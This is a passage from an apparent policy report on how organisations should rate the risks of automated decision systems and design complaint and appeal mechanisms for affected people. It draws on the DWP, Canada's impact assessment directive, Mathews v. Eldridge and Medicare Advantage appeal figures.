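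Some people are more exposed to errors. DWP's fraud model, for example, made non-UK nationals more likely to face a needless check, whatever their income or fluency in English. Others lose more from the same error, such as a claimant with no savings whose rent is due the day the payment should have arrived. A third group is less able to complain, perhaps because they cannot read the decision letter, are too ill to deal with it, or fear retaliation by the organisation.

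One person may have only one of these problems. A foreign lawyer with a good salary may face more checks than her neighbours, but she can absorb a delay and write an excellent complaint. When the three coincide, they multiply. The loss that a person can expect to be left with is roughly

chance of an error × loss if it happens × chance that nobody corrects it in time.

Suppose one claimant has a 1% chance of an error that would cost him £10, and a 50% chance that the error goes uncorrected. His expected loss is 5p. Another claimant has a 2% chance of an error that would cost her £100, because her landlord charges for late rent, and a 90% chance that it goes uncorrected. Her expected loss is £1.80, which is 36 times his, although none of the individual differences between them exceeds a factor of ten. The figures are invented, and many harms have no price, but the calculation shows why an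 organisation that considers only one kind of vulnerability can badly underestimate the others.

The remedy depends on the kind of vulnerability. If a group is more exposed, the organisation needs to change the model or the data. If people stand to lose more, it can handle their cases first or delay the harmful step until someone has reviewed it.

Priority is much less useful to people who struggle to complain, because it helps only those who have already complained. Suppose an organisation wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Of these, 900 can easily use the complaints form, and 20% of them (180 people) do. The other 100 cannot read the refusal letter, and only 2% of them (two people) complain. Even if the organisation reviewed those two complaints within an hour, the other 98 people would still have a wrong refusal that nobody had reviewed.

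These people need a mechanism that relies less on their own initiative. The organisation could have staff check a sample of refusals that nobody has contested, or reopen similar cases whenever one complaint succeeds. It could also make the channel easier to use and accept complaints from a relative or a charity. IFC draws a similar distinction, asking for "differentiated measures" in paragraph 12 so that harm does not fall disproportionately on vulnerable people, and separately in paragraph 27 so that they can take part effectively in consultations. IFC also requires a company that relies on representatives to make every reasonable effort to verify that they reflect the community's views and will report back faithfully.

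One objection to differentiated measures is that the organisation must first find out who is vulnerable. That can mean collecting information about health, income or nationality from people who have good reason not to share it, and a fraud department might later use it against them. IFC recognises part of the problem and tells companies not to disclose such information in a way that identifies individuals or households. In many cases it is better not to collect it. If the standard procedure works for someone who reads poorly and has no computer, she does not have to disclose either fact. The organisation can find out who stands to lose most by asking every complainant what will happen if the decision stands for another week.

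### Rating each right separately

An organisation that has considered severity, likelihood and vulnerability still has to record a judgement it can act on. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers one method. The European Commission's research directorate issued this note in May 2026 for scientists seeking EU money for projects that use AI. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, wrote the note and describes its method as aligned with the AI Act, but the note "does not constitute official EU guidance".

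*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Commission's method for assessing risks to rights. The assessor takes each right that the system might affect, such as privacy, equal treatment or health, and rates the risk to it as low, medium, high or very high. The rating reflects how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, how severe it would be and how hard it would be to repair. The assessor does not convert the ratings into numbers or average them across rights.

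A tenant-screening company might rate the risk to data protection as medium, because wrong records are fairly common but easy to correct. It might rate the risk to equal treatment as high and the risk to applicants' housing as very high. The company should be ready to handle a different kind of complaint for each of these risks.

Averaging the ratings for different rights can hide a severe harm. Suppose an organisation scores the four levels, from low to very high, as one to four. A system rated low for three rights and very high for a fourth averages 1.75, while a system rated medium for all four averages 2. The second system looks worse, although only the first threatens anyone with very serious harm. Averaging also treats the step from low to medium as equal to the step from high to very high, which nothing in the scale supports. It also lets an organisation offset a danger to people's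 health with an excellent record on privacy.

A single score, though, makes it easier to compare systems and to see whether one is improving from year to year. A council with twenty AI systems and one complaints team must decide which system to deal with first, and separate ratings do not show whether a very high risk to one right matters more than high risks to three. The council could get some of the benefit of a score without averaging if it ranked systems by their highest rating and used the other ratings to break ties.

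A four-level scale is also coarse. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that tables combining a few levels of likelihood and severity can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. Ratings also depend on how the factors are combined. In a method that Mantelero published with Maria Samantha Esposito in 2021, the number of people exposed counts towards likelihood, whereas the UN principles treat it as part of severity. A grave harm to three people could then get a lower rating because the small number exposed makes it look unlikely.

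Other weaknesses come from relying on judgement. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed developers, deployers and experts and concluded that many of those who build, sell or use high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically (FRA, 2025). Two such people could easily rate the same system differently, and a deployer has an obvious interest in the lower rating. A numerical score would look more precise but would not solve this, because it depends on the same judgements.

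Better forms may help a little. Mantelero (2024) argues in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* that questionnaires alone cannot capture the context in which a system operates, so they need a method for rating risk alongside them. In October 2026 the Catalan data protection authority released free software based on an earlier model from a working group that Mantelero led. The user describes the system, selects the rights at stake, enters four ratings for each, adds safeguards and gets a new rating for the remaining risk, according to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026). The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, cautions against reducing the assessment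 to a checklist.

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a separate draft questionnaire for deployers that the AI Act will require to assess their systems from December 2027. The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027, and deployers will have to use the final version.

Whichever form an organisation uses, if the rating will determine its feedback mechanism, the organisation should not count that mechanism among the safeguards that lower the rating. Otherwise it could use its complaints team to justify a low risk rating, then use that rating to justify keeping the team small.

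The organisation should also avoid averaging across people. Even if it rates each right separately, a single rating for equal treatment or health can still describe a typical person. A one-day delay in a benefit payment might deserve a low rating for claimants as a whole and a high one for those with no savings and rent due. The organisation should rate the worst-placed group separately and design the mechanism to work for them.

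## Choosing how much mechanism to provide

Once an organisation has rated the stakes, it has to choose a mechanism, which could be anything from an email address that somebody reads to independent review of each case before anything happens to the person. American judges and Canadian officials have each developed a way to make this choice for public bodies, and companies can borrow from both. The organisation can then use a rough cost-benefit calculation to judge whether a better mechanism is worth providing.

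### Three factors from an American court

George Eldridge received US disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency checked whether he was still disabled. It sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. His payments stopped anyway. He could have asked for a hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, but he sued for the right to a hearing before the payments stopped.

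He lost. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the amount of procedure the government owes someone depends on three factors:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and how much another safeguard would probably help
3. the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would take

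The judges assessed the private interest by comparing Eldridge with the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case in which the court had required a full hearing before payments stopped. Welfare went to people "on the very margin of subsistence", who might have nothing to live on while they waited. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and a worker who lost them might have savings, a working spouse or other public help.

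The risk of error also seemed lower. Officials relied mainly on doctors' written reports, and Eldridge could answer these in writing after his representative had seen the file. A hearing would therefore have added less than in a typical welfare case. On the government's interest, the judges thought that a hearing for everyone who wanted one would cost far more than it was worth.

The court designed its rule for typical cases, and Eldridge's was not one of them. Justice William Brennan pointed out in his dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession. An organisation that borrows the three factors should therefore apply them to the worst-off group as well as to the typical person.

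The ruling binds American public bodies, but anyone can use the factors. They can be applied, for example, to the woman whom DWP refused a Universal Credit advance because of another claimant's debt. People ask for advances because they cannot cover their bills, so her interest is closer to a welfare recipient's than to a typical disability claimant's. An employee reading the file may not be able to tell two women with the same name apart, but asking the claimant one question would probably settle it.

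The burden on DWP would be small. Staff refused about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, or roughly 45 a week. A 20-minute call to each claimant before refusal would take about 15 hours a week in total, less than half of one employee's time. All three factors support making the call, but not holding a formal hearing before every refusal, which would cost much more and catch few additional mistakes of this kind.

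The factors help an organisation compare particular safeguards, but they do not show how much weight to give each one. Brennan and the majority considered the same case and disagreed. Canada's government has tried to make such judgements more consistent by scoring them.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canadian federal departments must follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019. It applies to software that makes, or helps make, decisions affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions and applies to systems that produce a score for an officer who then decides. It would probably cover a Canadian equivalent of DWP's fraud model.

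The government last amended the directive in June 2025. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada, notes that existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply.

A department must complete and publish a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, before it launches a system. The version dated May 2026 has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, and questions about the effects on people and the environment are worth up to 52. The rest cover the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

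Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and a process for challenging decisions. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points can deduct 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage, determines the system's level.

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Explanation | Expert reviewers | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
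| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief, easy to reverse | General, published | None | Software may decide |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | Individual, with any refusal | At least one | Software may decide |
| III | 51–75% | High, possibly lasting, hard to reverse | Individual, with any refusal | At least one | A person decides |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent, irreversible | Individual, with any refusal | At least two | A person decides |

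The score ranges come from the 2026 tool. The duties are those found in both the directive's 2023 text and the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft for the latest amendments. Both texts also require approval from the department's most senior official for a level III system, and from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, for a level IV system.

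Departments must give people a way to challenge decisions at every level. The 2024 draft added that these routes should be "timely, effective, and easy to access". It also proposed that departments record complaints and cases where staff overrode the software, and use those records to correct problems.

A low score therefore does not remove the right to complain. But the levels mostly determine how much care a department takes before it makes a decision. Apart from the explanation, requirements for what happens afterwards vary little by level, including how quickly someone reviews a complaint and whether the decision stands in the meantime. An organisation that borrows the Canadian levels will have to add those requirements to each level itself.

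The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine learning tool used in Employment Insurance describe a level I system, with a score of 30 points. Staff check a random sample of the claims for which the tool predicts no change in benefits, and if a client asks about a file, an officer recalculates the claim. This is a sensible light mechanism because the client does not have to prove anything and the sample can catch errors nobody has noticed. However, the 2023 directive did not require notice at level I, so a client might have had no reason to ask. The 2024 draft proposed notice at every level.

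### Problems with adding up points

Canada's questionnaire has the same weakness as other systems that add or average different risks: low scores on some risks can offset a very high score on another. A system that earned all 52 points for its effects and all 8 for the type of decision, but none for anything else, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, and land at level II, where software may make the final decision. A real system with such grave effects would almost certainly collect more points elsewhere, for instance by using personal data, but a department could still lower a dangerous system's rating by having tidy data. It would be safer to let a very high score for effects on people set a minimum level.

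The deduction for safeguards can also lower a system's level. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is level III. The deduction reduces its score to 45%, which is level II, so a person no longer has to make the final decision. Some of the safeguard points come from the complaints procedure itself, and those points should not count towards a lower rating.

Departments that do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This probably makes the form easier to finish, but it also lets a department get a lower rating by knowing less about its system. A deployer that adapts the questionnaire should treat an unknown risk as high until somebody has checked.

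The directive also leaves out many affected third parties. It protects the individuals and businesses that a department makes decisions about, so it would not help a pedestrian or a neighbourhood. The scope guide excludes email spam filters, and the Canada Revenue Agency is exempt.

Publishing the assessments before launch is a strength because outsiders can dispute a department's answers, but it does not give them a way to change a decision. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems in the AI register that Canada released in November 2025. It found that the entries contain little about the discretion of the staff who work with the systems, and warned that such registers risk offering "visibility without contestability".

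### Estimating what complaints are worth

Neither the three factors nor the four levels can show whether it is worth spending another $100,000 on a complaints team. For that, an organisation can estimate how much harm the complaints will undo each year:

people affected × error rate × share who notice × share of those who complain × share of harm recoverable × harm per error

It should then add the value of preventing future errors by fixing their causes, and subtract the mechanism's fixed costs and the cost of handling each case.

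Suppose an agency's software flags 40,000 people a year for suspected fraud, and each flag stops a payment. All figures are invented. About 5% of the flags are wrong, and each wrong flag costs the person $3,000 in missed payments, late fees and other losses. The agency spends $200,000 a year to run its feedback mechanism, plus $150 on each of the 1,800 complaints it receives.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
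|---|---|---|
| People wrongly flagged | 40,000 × 5% | 2,000 |
| Those who notice | 2,000 × 90% | 1,800 |
| Those who complain | 1,800 × 30% | 540 |
| Harm recovered for each | $3,000 × 70% | $2,100 |
| Total harm recovered | 540 × $2,100 | $1,134,000 |
| Cost of the mechanism | $200,000 + (1,800 × $150) | $470,000 |
| Net benefit | $1,134,000 − $470,000 | $664,000 |

The number of complaints and the number of wrongly flagged people who notice are both 1,800, but this is a coincidence. Only 540 of the complaints are valid, and the other 1,260 come from people whom the software flagged correctly. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every valid complaint, which no real team will manage.

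The mechanism is clearly worth having, but complaints recover only 19% of the $6 million that the errors cost people. Most of the loss comes from the 1,260 wrongly flagged people who notice the problem but never complain.

The agency might reach them with a clearer letter that explains how to complain. If the letter doubled both valid and invalid complaints, the agency would recover $2,268,000 at a cost of $740,000. The net benefit would rise from $664,000 to $1,528,000, so the clearer letter would be worth up to $864,000 a year.

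In this example, a complaint costs $150 to handle and a valid one recovers $2,100, so the extra complaints prompted by a clearer letter pay for themselves if at least one in 14 is valid. Managers may worry that most of these complaints will come from people with no case, but that alone would not justify making the form harder to find.

A poor mechanism can make providing one at all look like a waste of money. Suppose only 10% of wrongly flagged people noticed the error, and total complaints fell proportionally, to 200. The agency would recover $126,000 and spend $230,000. An accountant might recommend closing the mechanism, although the same 2,000 people would still be losing $6 million. When a mechanism costs more than it recovers, the organisation should first check whether people know that the system has affected them.

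Whether a mechanism is worth its fixed cost also depends on how many people an organization flags. With the original figures, the mechanism produces about $21.60 of benefit per flagged person before fixed costs, so the agency would need to flag roughly 9,300 people a year to cover the $200,000. A housing association with forty flats will never flag that many, which is another reason for it to share a mechanism.

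The people who benefit from a mechanism are usually not the ones who pay for it. The agency spends $470,000, while the $1,134,000 goes to the people it wronged, so the mechanism would look like a pure loss in the agency's own accounts. The agency might even count the payments it restores as a further cost, which would be a mistake because it already owed that money.

### Adding the value of a repair

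Using complaints to find faults can be worth more than the money the complainants recover. Suppose the 540 valid complaints show that a fault in name matching causes a quarter of all the errors. Fixing it would save 500 people a year $3,000 each, or $1.5 million in total, and most of them would never have complained.

Complaints would have recovered $283,500 of that loss even if the fault had remained. To avoid counting that amount twice, the agency should count only the remaining $1,216,500 as the benefit of the repair. This is still more than the agency recovered through all the individual complaints, and the benefit recurs each year that the fault would otherwise have lasted. The agency should subtract the price of the repair and credit the mechanism only if the agency's own testing would not have found the fault.

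### Two million emails

The balance between recovering losses and fixing causes varies between systems. Suppose a company's software agent sends two million emails a year, and 5% of them go to the wrong person. Each of these 100,000 mistakes wastes about 30 cents' worth of the recipient's time. The total harm is about $30,000 a year, and the recipients can't recover the time they lost.

If 1% of recipients complained and the company spent $150 on each case, it would spend $150,000 to investigate $30,000 of harm. The company should instead use a cheaper mechanism that lets recipients stop further messages with one click and uses software to group the reports, so that an employee can look for a common cause. If that employee found a fault in the address list and fixing it prevented 80% of the mistakes, recipients would save $24,000 worth of time a year.

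A few reports will be far more serious, such as one from a supplier who has shipped goods because of a mistaken order. The company needs a way to pass these to someone who can deal with them individually.

### Twenty fabricated images

An image generator can present the opposite problem. Suppose people use one to fabricate sexual images of 20 women a year. The developer can stop those users from making more, keep the evidence, and alert the websites where the images appear. It cannot undo what people have already seen, so the share of harm it can prevent falls as the images spread.

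If that share halves every 12 hours, a developer that takes six hours to act can prevent about 71% of the harm, while one that takes 48 hours, the limit that the US Take It Down Act sets for platforms, can prevent only about 6%. Acting eight times as fast therefore prevents more than eleven times as much harm, whereas doubling the number of victims who complain would only double the benefit. The real rate of spread will vary by case, but the developer should spend its money on staff who can act at night and at weekends.

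Such a service might cost $200,000 a year, or $10,000 for each of the 20 women. Whether that is good value depends on the dollar value of the harm, which has no market price. A developer that counted only lost earnings might conclude that the service was too expensive.

### What the calculation leaves out

Measuring harm in money tends to undervalue harm to poor people. If a wrongful flag makes people miss a day's work, a lawyer might lose $800 and a cleaner $100. A formula based on earnings would justify spending eight times as much to protect the lawyer, although the cleaner may be the one who cannot pay her rent. Asking people how much they would pay to avoid the harm has the same problem, because people with less money can offer less.

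Economists can partly correct for this by giving more weight to losses that fall on poorer people. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to evaluating public spending, suggests a method that counts a dollar lost by someone on half the median income about 2.5 times as much as a dollar lost by someone on the median. That poorer person's $3,000 loss would then count as roughly $7,400. An organisation that does not know people's incomes can at least value the same harm equally for everyone, and separately estimate what happens to people with no savings.

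Assigning weights does not solve the problem of rights, though. Jerry Mashaw criticized the American test on these grounds in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication in Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), arguing that the judges had focused on the accuracy of decisions and neglected other reasons for fair procedure, such as dignity and equality.

The agency's calculation has the same fault. The agency counts the 1,260 complaints as a pure cost because they came from people whom the software flagged correctly, and so recover nothing. But someone who loses a payment has good reason to want an explanation and a chance to answer, even if the decision turns out to be right, and cannot know beforehand whether a complaint will succeed.

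The best reply is to set a minimum that applies regardless of the calculation's result. The U.S. Supreme Court did this in the same ruling that weighed the cost of hearings. It accepted that the government must give people "some form of hearing" before finally taking their property, and the dispute was over when to hold the hearing and how elaborate to make it. Canada likewise requires a way to challenge decisions at every level, including the lowest.

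Anyone who passes the threshold test for a feedback mechanism should be able to reach a person and have an obvious mistake corrected. Someone who stands to lose something important, such as a home or an income, should also get reasons and a review before the loss becomes final. An organisation can use the calculation to help decide what to provide beyond that minimum, but should never use it to justify providing less.

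A minimum may force an agency with a fixed budget to fund reviews with money that could have gone to other claimants, which is a reason to keep the minimum simple. Organisations may also treat the minimum as all they need to do, so the calculation is worth repeating each year with better figures.

### Four levels of provision

An organisation can choose between four levels of provision, each including everything in the levels below it. The worst harm the system could plausibly do to the worst-placed group should determine the starting level. At every level, the number of victims affects how much to spend on finding shared causes.

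Individual cases can then move up, as with the supplier who ships goods because of a mistaken order.

At the highest level, the organisation suspends its action while someone independent reviews the case. This follows the reasoning in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that back pay comes too late for a person who has nothing to live on. Suspension is straightforward when the organisation is about to end a benefit or evict someone. When it has refused a request, there is nothing to suspend, so it would have to provide the disputed thing provisionally, for example by paying the advance or holding the flat for a few days. DWP's risk in paying an advance is limited, because claimants have to repay the money anyway.

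Some people will complain only to gain time, and a fast review is the best protection against that. Suspending an action while a complaint is reviewed can also hurt other people. If a website restored an intimate image whenever the person who posted it complained, the woman in the image would suffer during the review. An organisation should suspend an action only if the delay does not expose someone else to equally serious harm.

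The time limits below are starting points, and an organisation should shorten them whenever the harm will become hard to undo sooner.

| Level | Stakes for the worst-placed group | What the organisation provides | Time limit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitored contact address | Trivial, easy to reverse | Staff read reports, stop repeated errors and fix common causes | Read within two working days | An agent's email reaches the wrong person |
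| 2. Individual correction | Moderate, short-term | An action identifier, and a correction or a reasoned refusal | Answer within two weeks | A camera system charges the wrong driver |
| 3. Full review | Serious, or hard to reverse | Notice and reasons, review by a person who can change the result, a remedy, and a route to an outside body | Decide before the loss becomes final | A landlord rejects a tenant over someone else's eviction |
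| 4. Suspension pending independent review | Grave or irreversible | The action stops, or the person provisionally gets what is in dispute, until an independent reviewer decides | Suspend the same day, decide within days | An agency is about to stop a family's only income |

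## Making the channel known and usable

In the hypothetical example of the agency with the fraud software, 70% of the wrongly flagged people who noticed the error never complained. American health insurers have to report how often people object to refusals, and an even smaller share do, though these figures include justified refusals.

### One refusal in nine

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. They usually require prior authorisation for expensive care, meaning the insurer must approve the care before the patient receives it. If the insurer refuses, the patient or her doctor can appeal.

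KFF, a health policy research group, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. That makes about 380,000 successful appeals and 3.6 million refusals that nobody challenged. KFF notes that some appeals may have succeeded only because the first request lacked a document. People with strong cases are also probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate can't simply be applied to people who didn't appeal.

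The figures for 2025 are less complete. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the success rate at 67%, but this covers only non-urgent requests at the six largest insurers, so it may not be a fall. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, which leaves 11.5% as the latest overall appeal rate.

In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed requests to enter a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares the results with the inspector general's figures for two kinds of care that are more expensive.

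| Care requested | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% |

People appealed least often where appeals almost always succeeded, and they may not have known their chances. KFF adds that insurers may give way to avoid an independent review, where a loss can lower the plan's public rating. Some of the 95% of appeals that succeeded may therefore reflect insurers' caution more than the quality of their first decisions.

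None of this shows whether AI makes refusals worse. In a survey of 93 insurers cited in KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), 84% used AI or machine learning for some task, and prior authorisation was among the uses. But the published figures don't separate refusals that software influenced from the rest, and Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that Medicare's administrators don't require insurers to disclose how they use predictive technology. A bill in Congress would require plans to report how many requests they approve or refuse with the help of such technology. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether patients appeal AI-assisted refusals more or less often than others, or how often those appeals succeed.

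The figures show how rarely people use a channel even in favourable conditions. These patients have an account with the insurer, and many have a doctor's office that knows how to appeal. A pedestrian or a rejected tenant has neither and will probably complain less.

### Interviews in Chennai and Boston

In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Naveena Karusala and three colleagues studied why people do or don't contest bad outcomes from land and housing services that did not use algorithms. In 2023 they interviewed 29 people near Chennai in India, where families from the Irula, a historically marginalised tribal community, were applying for land deeds: 20 applicants, three workers from a charity that helped them, and six officials. In Greater Boston they interviewed 15 people: six applicants for public housing or rent vouchers, two case managers, three lawyers and four housing authority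 staff.

The researchers reached many of the applicants through charities, lawyers and case managers, so people who gave up without such help are probably under-represented. The study can illustrate the obstacles, but it cannot show how common each one is.

Many obstacles arose before applicants had a decision they could appeal. Irula families lost wages travelling to government offices and paid to copy their documents. Officials sometimes denied receiving the application or asked for a bribe to acknowledge it. One Boston applicant followed up for about ten years, then found on a visit that her name was no longer on the waiting list, and staff told her to reapply.

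### Learning that a system acted

When an organisation has a person's address, it can tell her about the system before the decision, with the decision, or both. Early notice lets her correct a record before it does damage, but most people will ignore an early notice because nothing has gone wrong yet. If the notice comes with a refusal, she has a reason to read it. She should get both notices if her home or income is at stake.

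People do not always receive the notices sent to them. The Boston housing authority wrote to some applicants with criminal records before refusing them, so that they could explain the circumstances. Few replied, and a senior employee wondered whether the letters had arrived. A colleague would wait a couple of extra days before sending a refusal to an applicant whose address was a homeless shelter. This was thoughtful, but whether an applicant got the extra time depended on who handled the file.

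The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) would require deployers to send notice of an adverse outcome by two methods, such as email and post, if they have both addresses. This is a cheap way to reach more people. However, the draft treats people as notified once the deployer has sent the message to their last known address. A deployer that wants a reply should also follow up on returned letters and bounced emails, by telephone if the stakes are high.

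People whom the system only delays are easy to overlook because they get no refusal letter that could tell them about it. A claimant whose advance arrived a day late could get one line with the payment saying that an automated check had flagged her request. If a fraud department worries that this would help fraudsters learn what triggers a check, it could leave out the trigger and send the line only after closing the case.

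The simplest way to test a notice is to call a few dozen people the system has recently affected and ask whether they knew about it. The notice has failed if complainants keep saying they learned about the system from a journalist or a lawyer.

### Notice without an address

Operators cannot directly contact affected people they cannot identify, such as a passer-by or an unknown woman in a generated image. Notice of the feedback channel therefore has to appear where the system acts, in what it produces, or in a public place where people might look.

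| Method | Whom it suits | Main advantage | Main weakness | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | People scanned by a camera in a shop or street | They can read it while the system is acting on them | Many walk past, and blind people may miss it | People leaving the area cannot say who runs the system |
| Label on the output | People depicted or described in generated content | It can travel with the content | Cropping or copying can remove it | Victims send in copies with no label |
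| Contact details in a message | Recipients of an automated email or call | It reaches exactly the person affected | Fraudsters can imitate it | Recipients complain to their email provider instead |
| Public register | Residents, journalists and charities | It covers systems that nobody can see at work | Few people consult one before they suspect harm | Entries are out of date, or only professionals use them |

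A sign that says only "AI in use" is nearly useless. A shop that compares customers' faces with a list of suspected thieves should post a sign that says so, names the company responsible, and gives a telephone number for anyone its staff wrongly stop. A QR code takes up less space, but it excludes people without a smartphone. Driverless vehicles and software agents also need individual identifiers, because the company's name alone isn't enough to find the right record.

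An image's label can be visible or hidden in the file's data. Viewers can read a visible label, while hidden data can hold more detail and leaves the picture unmarked. But websites often remove hidden data from uploaded files, and screenshots do not preserve it. A developer that uses either kind of label should also let victims submit an image without its label to check whether the developer's system made it.

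Registers are the best way to reach people who help many individuals, though they are the weakest way to reach the individuals themselves. For example, a charity that has seen ten similar refusals can look up which system the council uses. Each entry needs a contact for complaints. Otherwise, the register will make systems visible without letting anyone contest them, a fault Das and colleagues found in Canada's register.

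If every shop door, email and street corner carries a notice, people will stop reading them, so the most prominent notices should be reserved for the systems that can do the most damage.

### Finding out who is responsible

A notice to a rejected tenant should usually name only the deployer, since the deployer should answer for the whole process. A full list of the companies behind her score would leave her to guess which of them made the mistake. If she writes to one of the others first, that company should forward her message and tell her who now has it. Her deadline should run from that first contact.

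The district near Chennai had an in-person version of this arrangement. On Mondays the district collector, its most senior appointed official, received petitions with the heads of the lower offices present. The researchers watched a charity worker hand an application to the collector, who called over the responsible officer and told him to deal with it. With everyone in the same place, no office could send the applicant to another. But the collector's office was a 45-minute bus ride from the centre of the area where the families lived.

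The charity's staff also kept copies of every application and asked officials to sign and date them at follow-up meetings. An online channel can automatically send a dated receipt with a reference number and a copy of the message. If complaints regularly pass through three departments before anyone answers, or people write again to ask whether their first message arrived, outsiders cannot tell who is responsible.

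### Reasons specific enough to challenge

The tenant needs reasons before she can object because, unlike a pedestrian who had to jump out of the way, she doesn't know what went wrong. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, a company could not simply say that the outcome followed from its internal standards. Saying that it relied on the applicant's credit score and length of employment would be specific enough.

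An applicant would still not know what length of employment the company had on file or what length it wanted. In an October comment about the revised draft on the website Contestability, Kerry Thornhill asks for details like these and for reasons that show how the software's output contributed to the decision. Thornhill separates the factors behind the output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it, and an applicant may need to dispute either.

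Suppose a screening company gives the tenant a risk score of 82 out of 100, and the landlord refuses anyone above 80 who has no guarantor. The August draft would require the notice to state the score and the kinds of personal data behind it, such as rental history. The tenant could object much more effectively if the notice also said that the company's records show an eviction from a particular address in a particular month, because she would see at once that the eviction was not hers. If the notice gave the landlord's rule too, she could point out that she had a guarantor.

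Companies worry about how much work this could create. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms, asked Colorado to let businesses deny human review of some high-volume decisions, such as job and credit card refusals, where review would be commercially unreasonable. The notice to the applicant would have to state clearly which criteria led to the refusal. Clear criteria would help people find mistakes but not get them corrected. A business could instead let everyone object, start with a quick check of the disputed fact, and reserve full review for cases the check doesn't settle.

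Even a good explanation of a decision is not enough for everyone. One Boston applicant successfully appealed after the authority refused her priority status, but she still did not know why it had refused her. Her case manager understood the reasons and guided her through the appeal. An organisation should therefore write a short explanation for the person affected and make the details available to whoever is helping them.

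Some people have a good objection and don't recognise it as one. Lawyers in Boston described tenants who apologised and promised the problem would not happen again, when they could have asked the authority to make allowance for a disability. A complaint form could list common grounds in plain words: the record is about someone else, it is out of date, the organisation did not know about an illness, or the organisation misapplied its own rule. The form also needs a free-text box, since the most useful complaint may be one nobody expected. If most first messages ask only why something happened, the notices are too vague.

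### Finding the channel and using it

The best place for the channel is inside the notice, because the affected person is already reading it. The channel should also be on the organisation's website for people who never got a notice, and using it should not require an account. If the only contact options are "sales" and "existing customers", an outsider may reasonably conclude that she can't use either.

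A web form is cheap and can collect the details staff need to find the record. A telephone line costs more but suits people who have difficulty writing or have an urgent problem. For serious decisions an organisation needs both, and preferably a postal address. It can also check its press office and social media accounts for complaints, which suggest that people could not find the proper channel. If many people abandon the form at the same question, that question is probably the obstacle.

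Language is harder because translating everything is expensive. Colorado's August draft would require notices only in the languages that a company ordinarily uses with the public. AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, welcomed this in place of a fixed list. The rule is workable for a bank's own customers, but a screening company's customers are landlords, so it might do all its business in English while scoring tenants who speak Spanish. Such a company should choose languages according to the people it affects. It could offer a free telephone interpreter in one sentence printed in several languages, which costs far less than translating every letter. In Boston, one employee sent a machine-translated letter if she happened to know that an applicant did not speak English.

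The Colorado draft would also require plain language, a way to request other formats, and online notices that meet recognised accessibility standards. This should help many blind and deaf people, but a well-coded form may not help someone with a cognitive impairment. A case manager in Boston described clients who said no at a hearing when they meant yes. People like these clients may need a supporter with them, the questions in advance, and a written summary to check before anyone relies on their answers.

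A free channel can still cost people a day's pay if it opens only in working hours. It helps to offer evening telephone hours and accept phone photographs of documents, and the organisation should never ask for papers it already holds. Short deadlines also make a channel harder to use. Boston applicants generally had ten days to respond to the housing authority, which wanted to fill scarce homes quickly. A case manager said the authority became more flexible once a lawyer was involved. If extensions are available, the letter should mention them so that people without lawyers can ask too.

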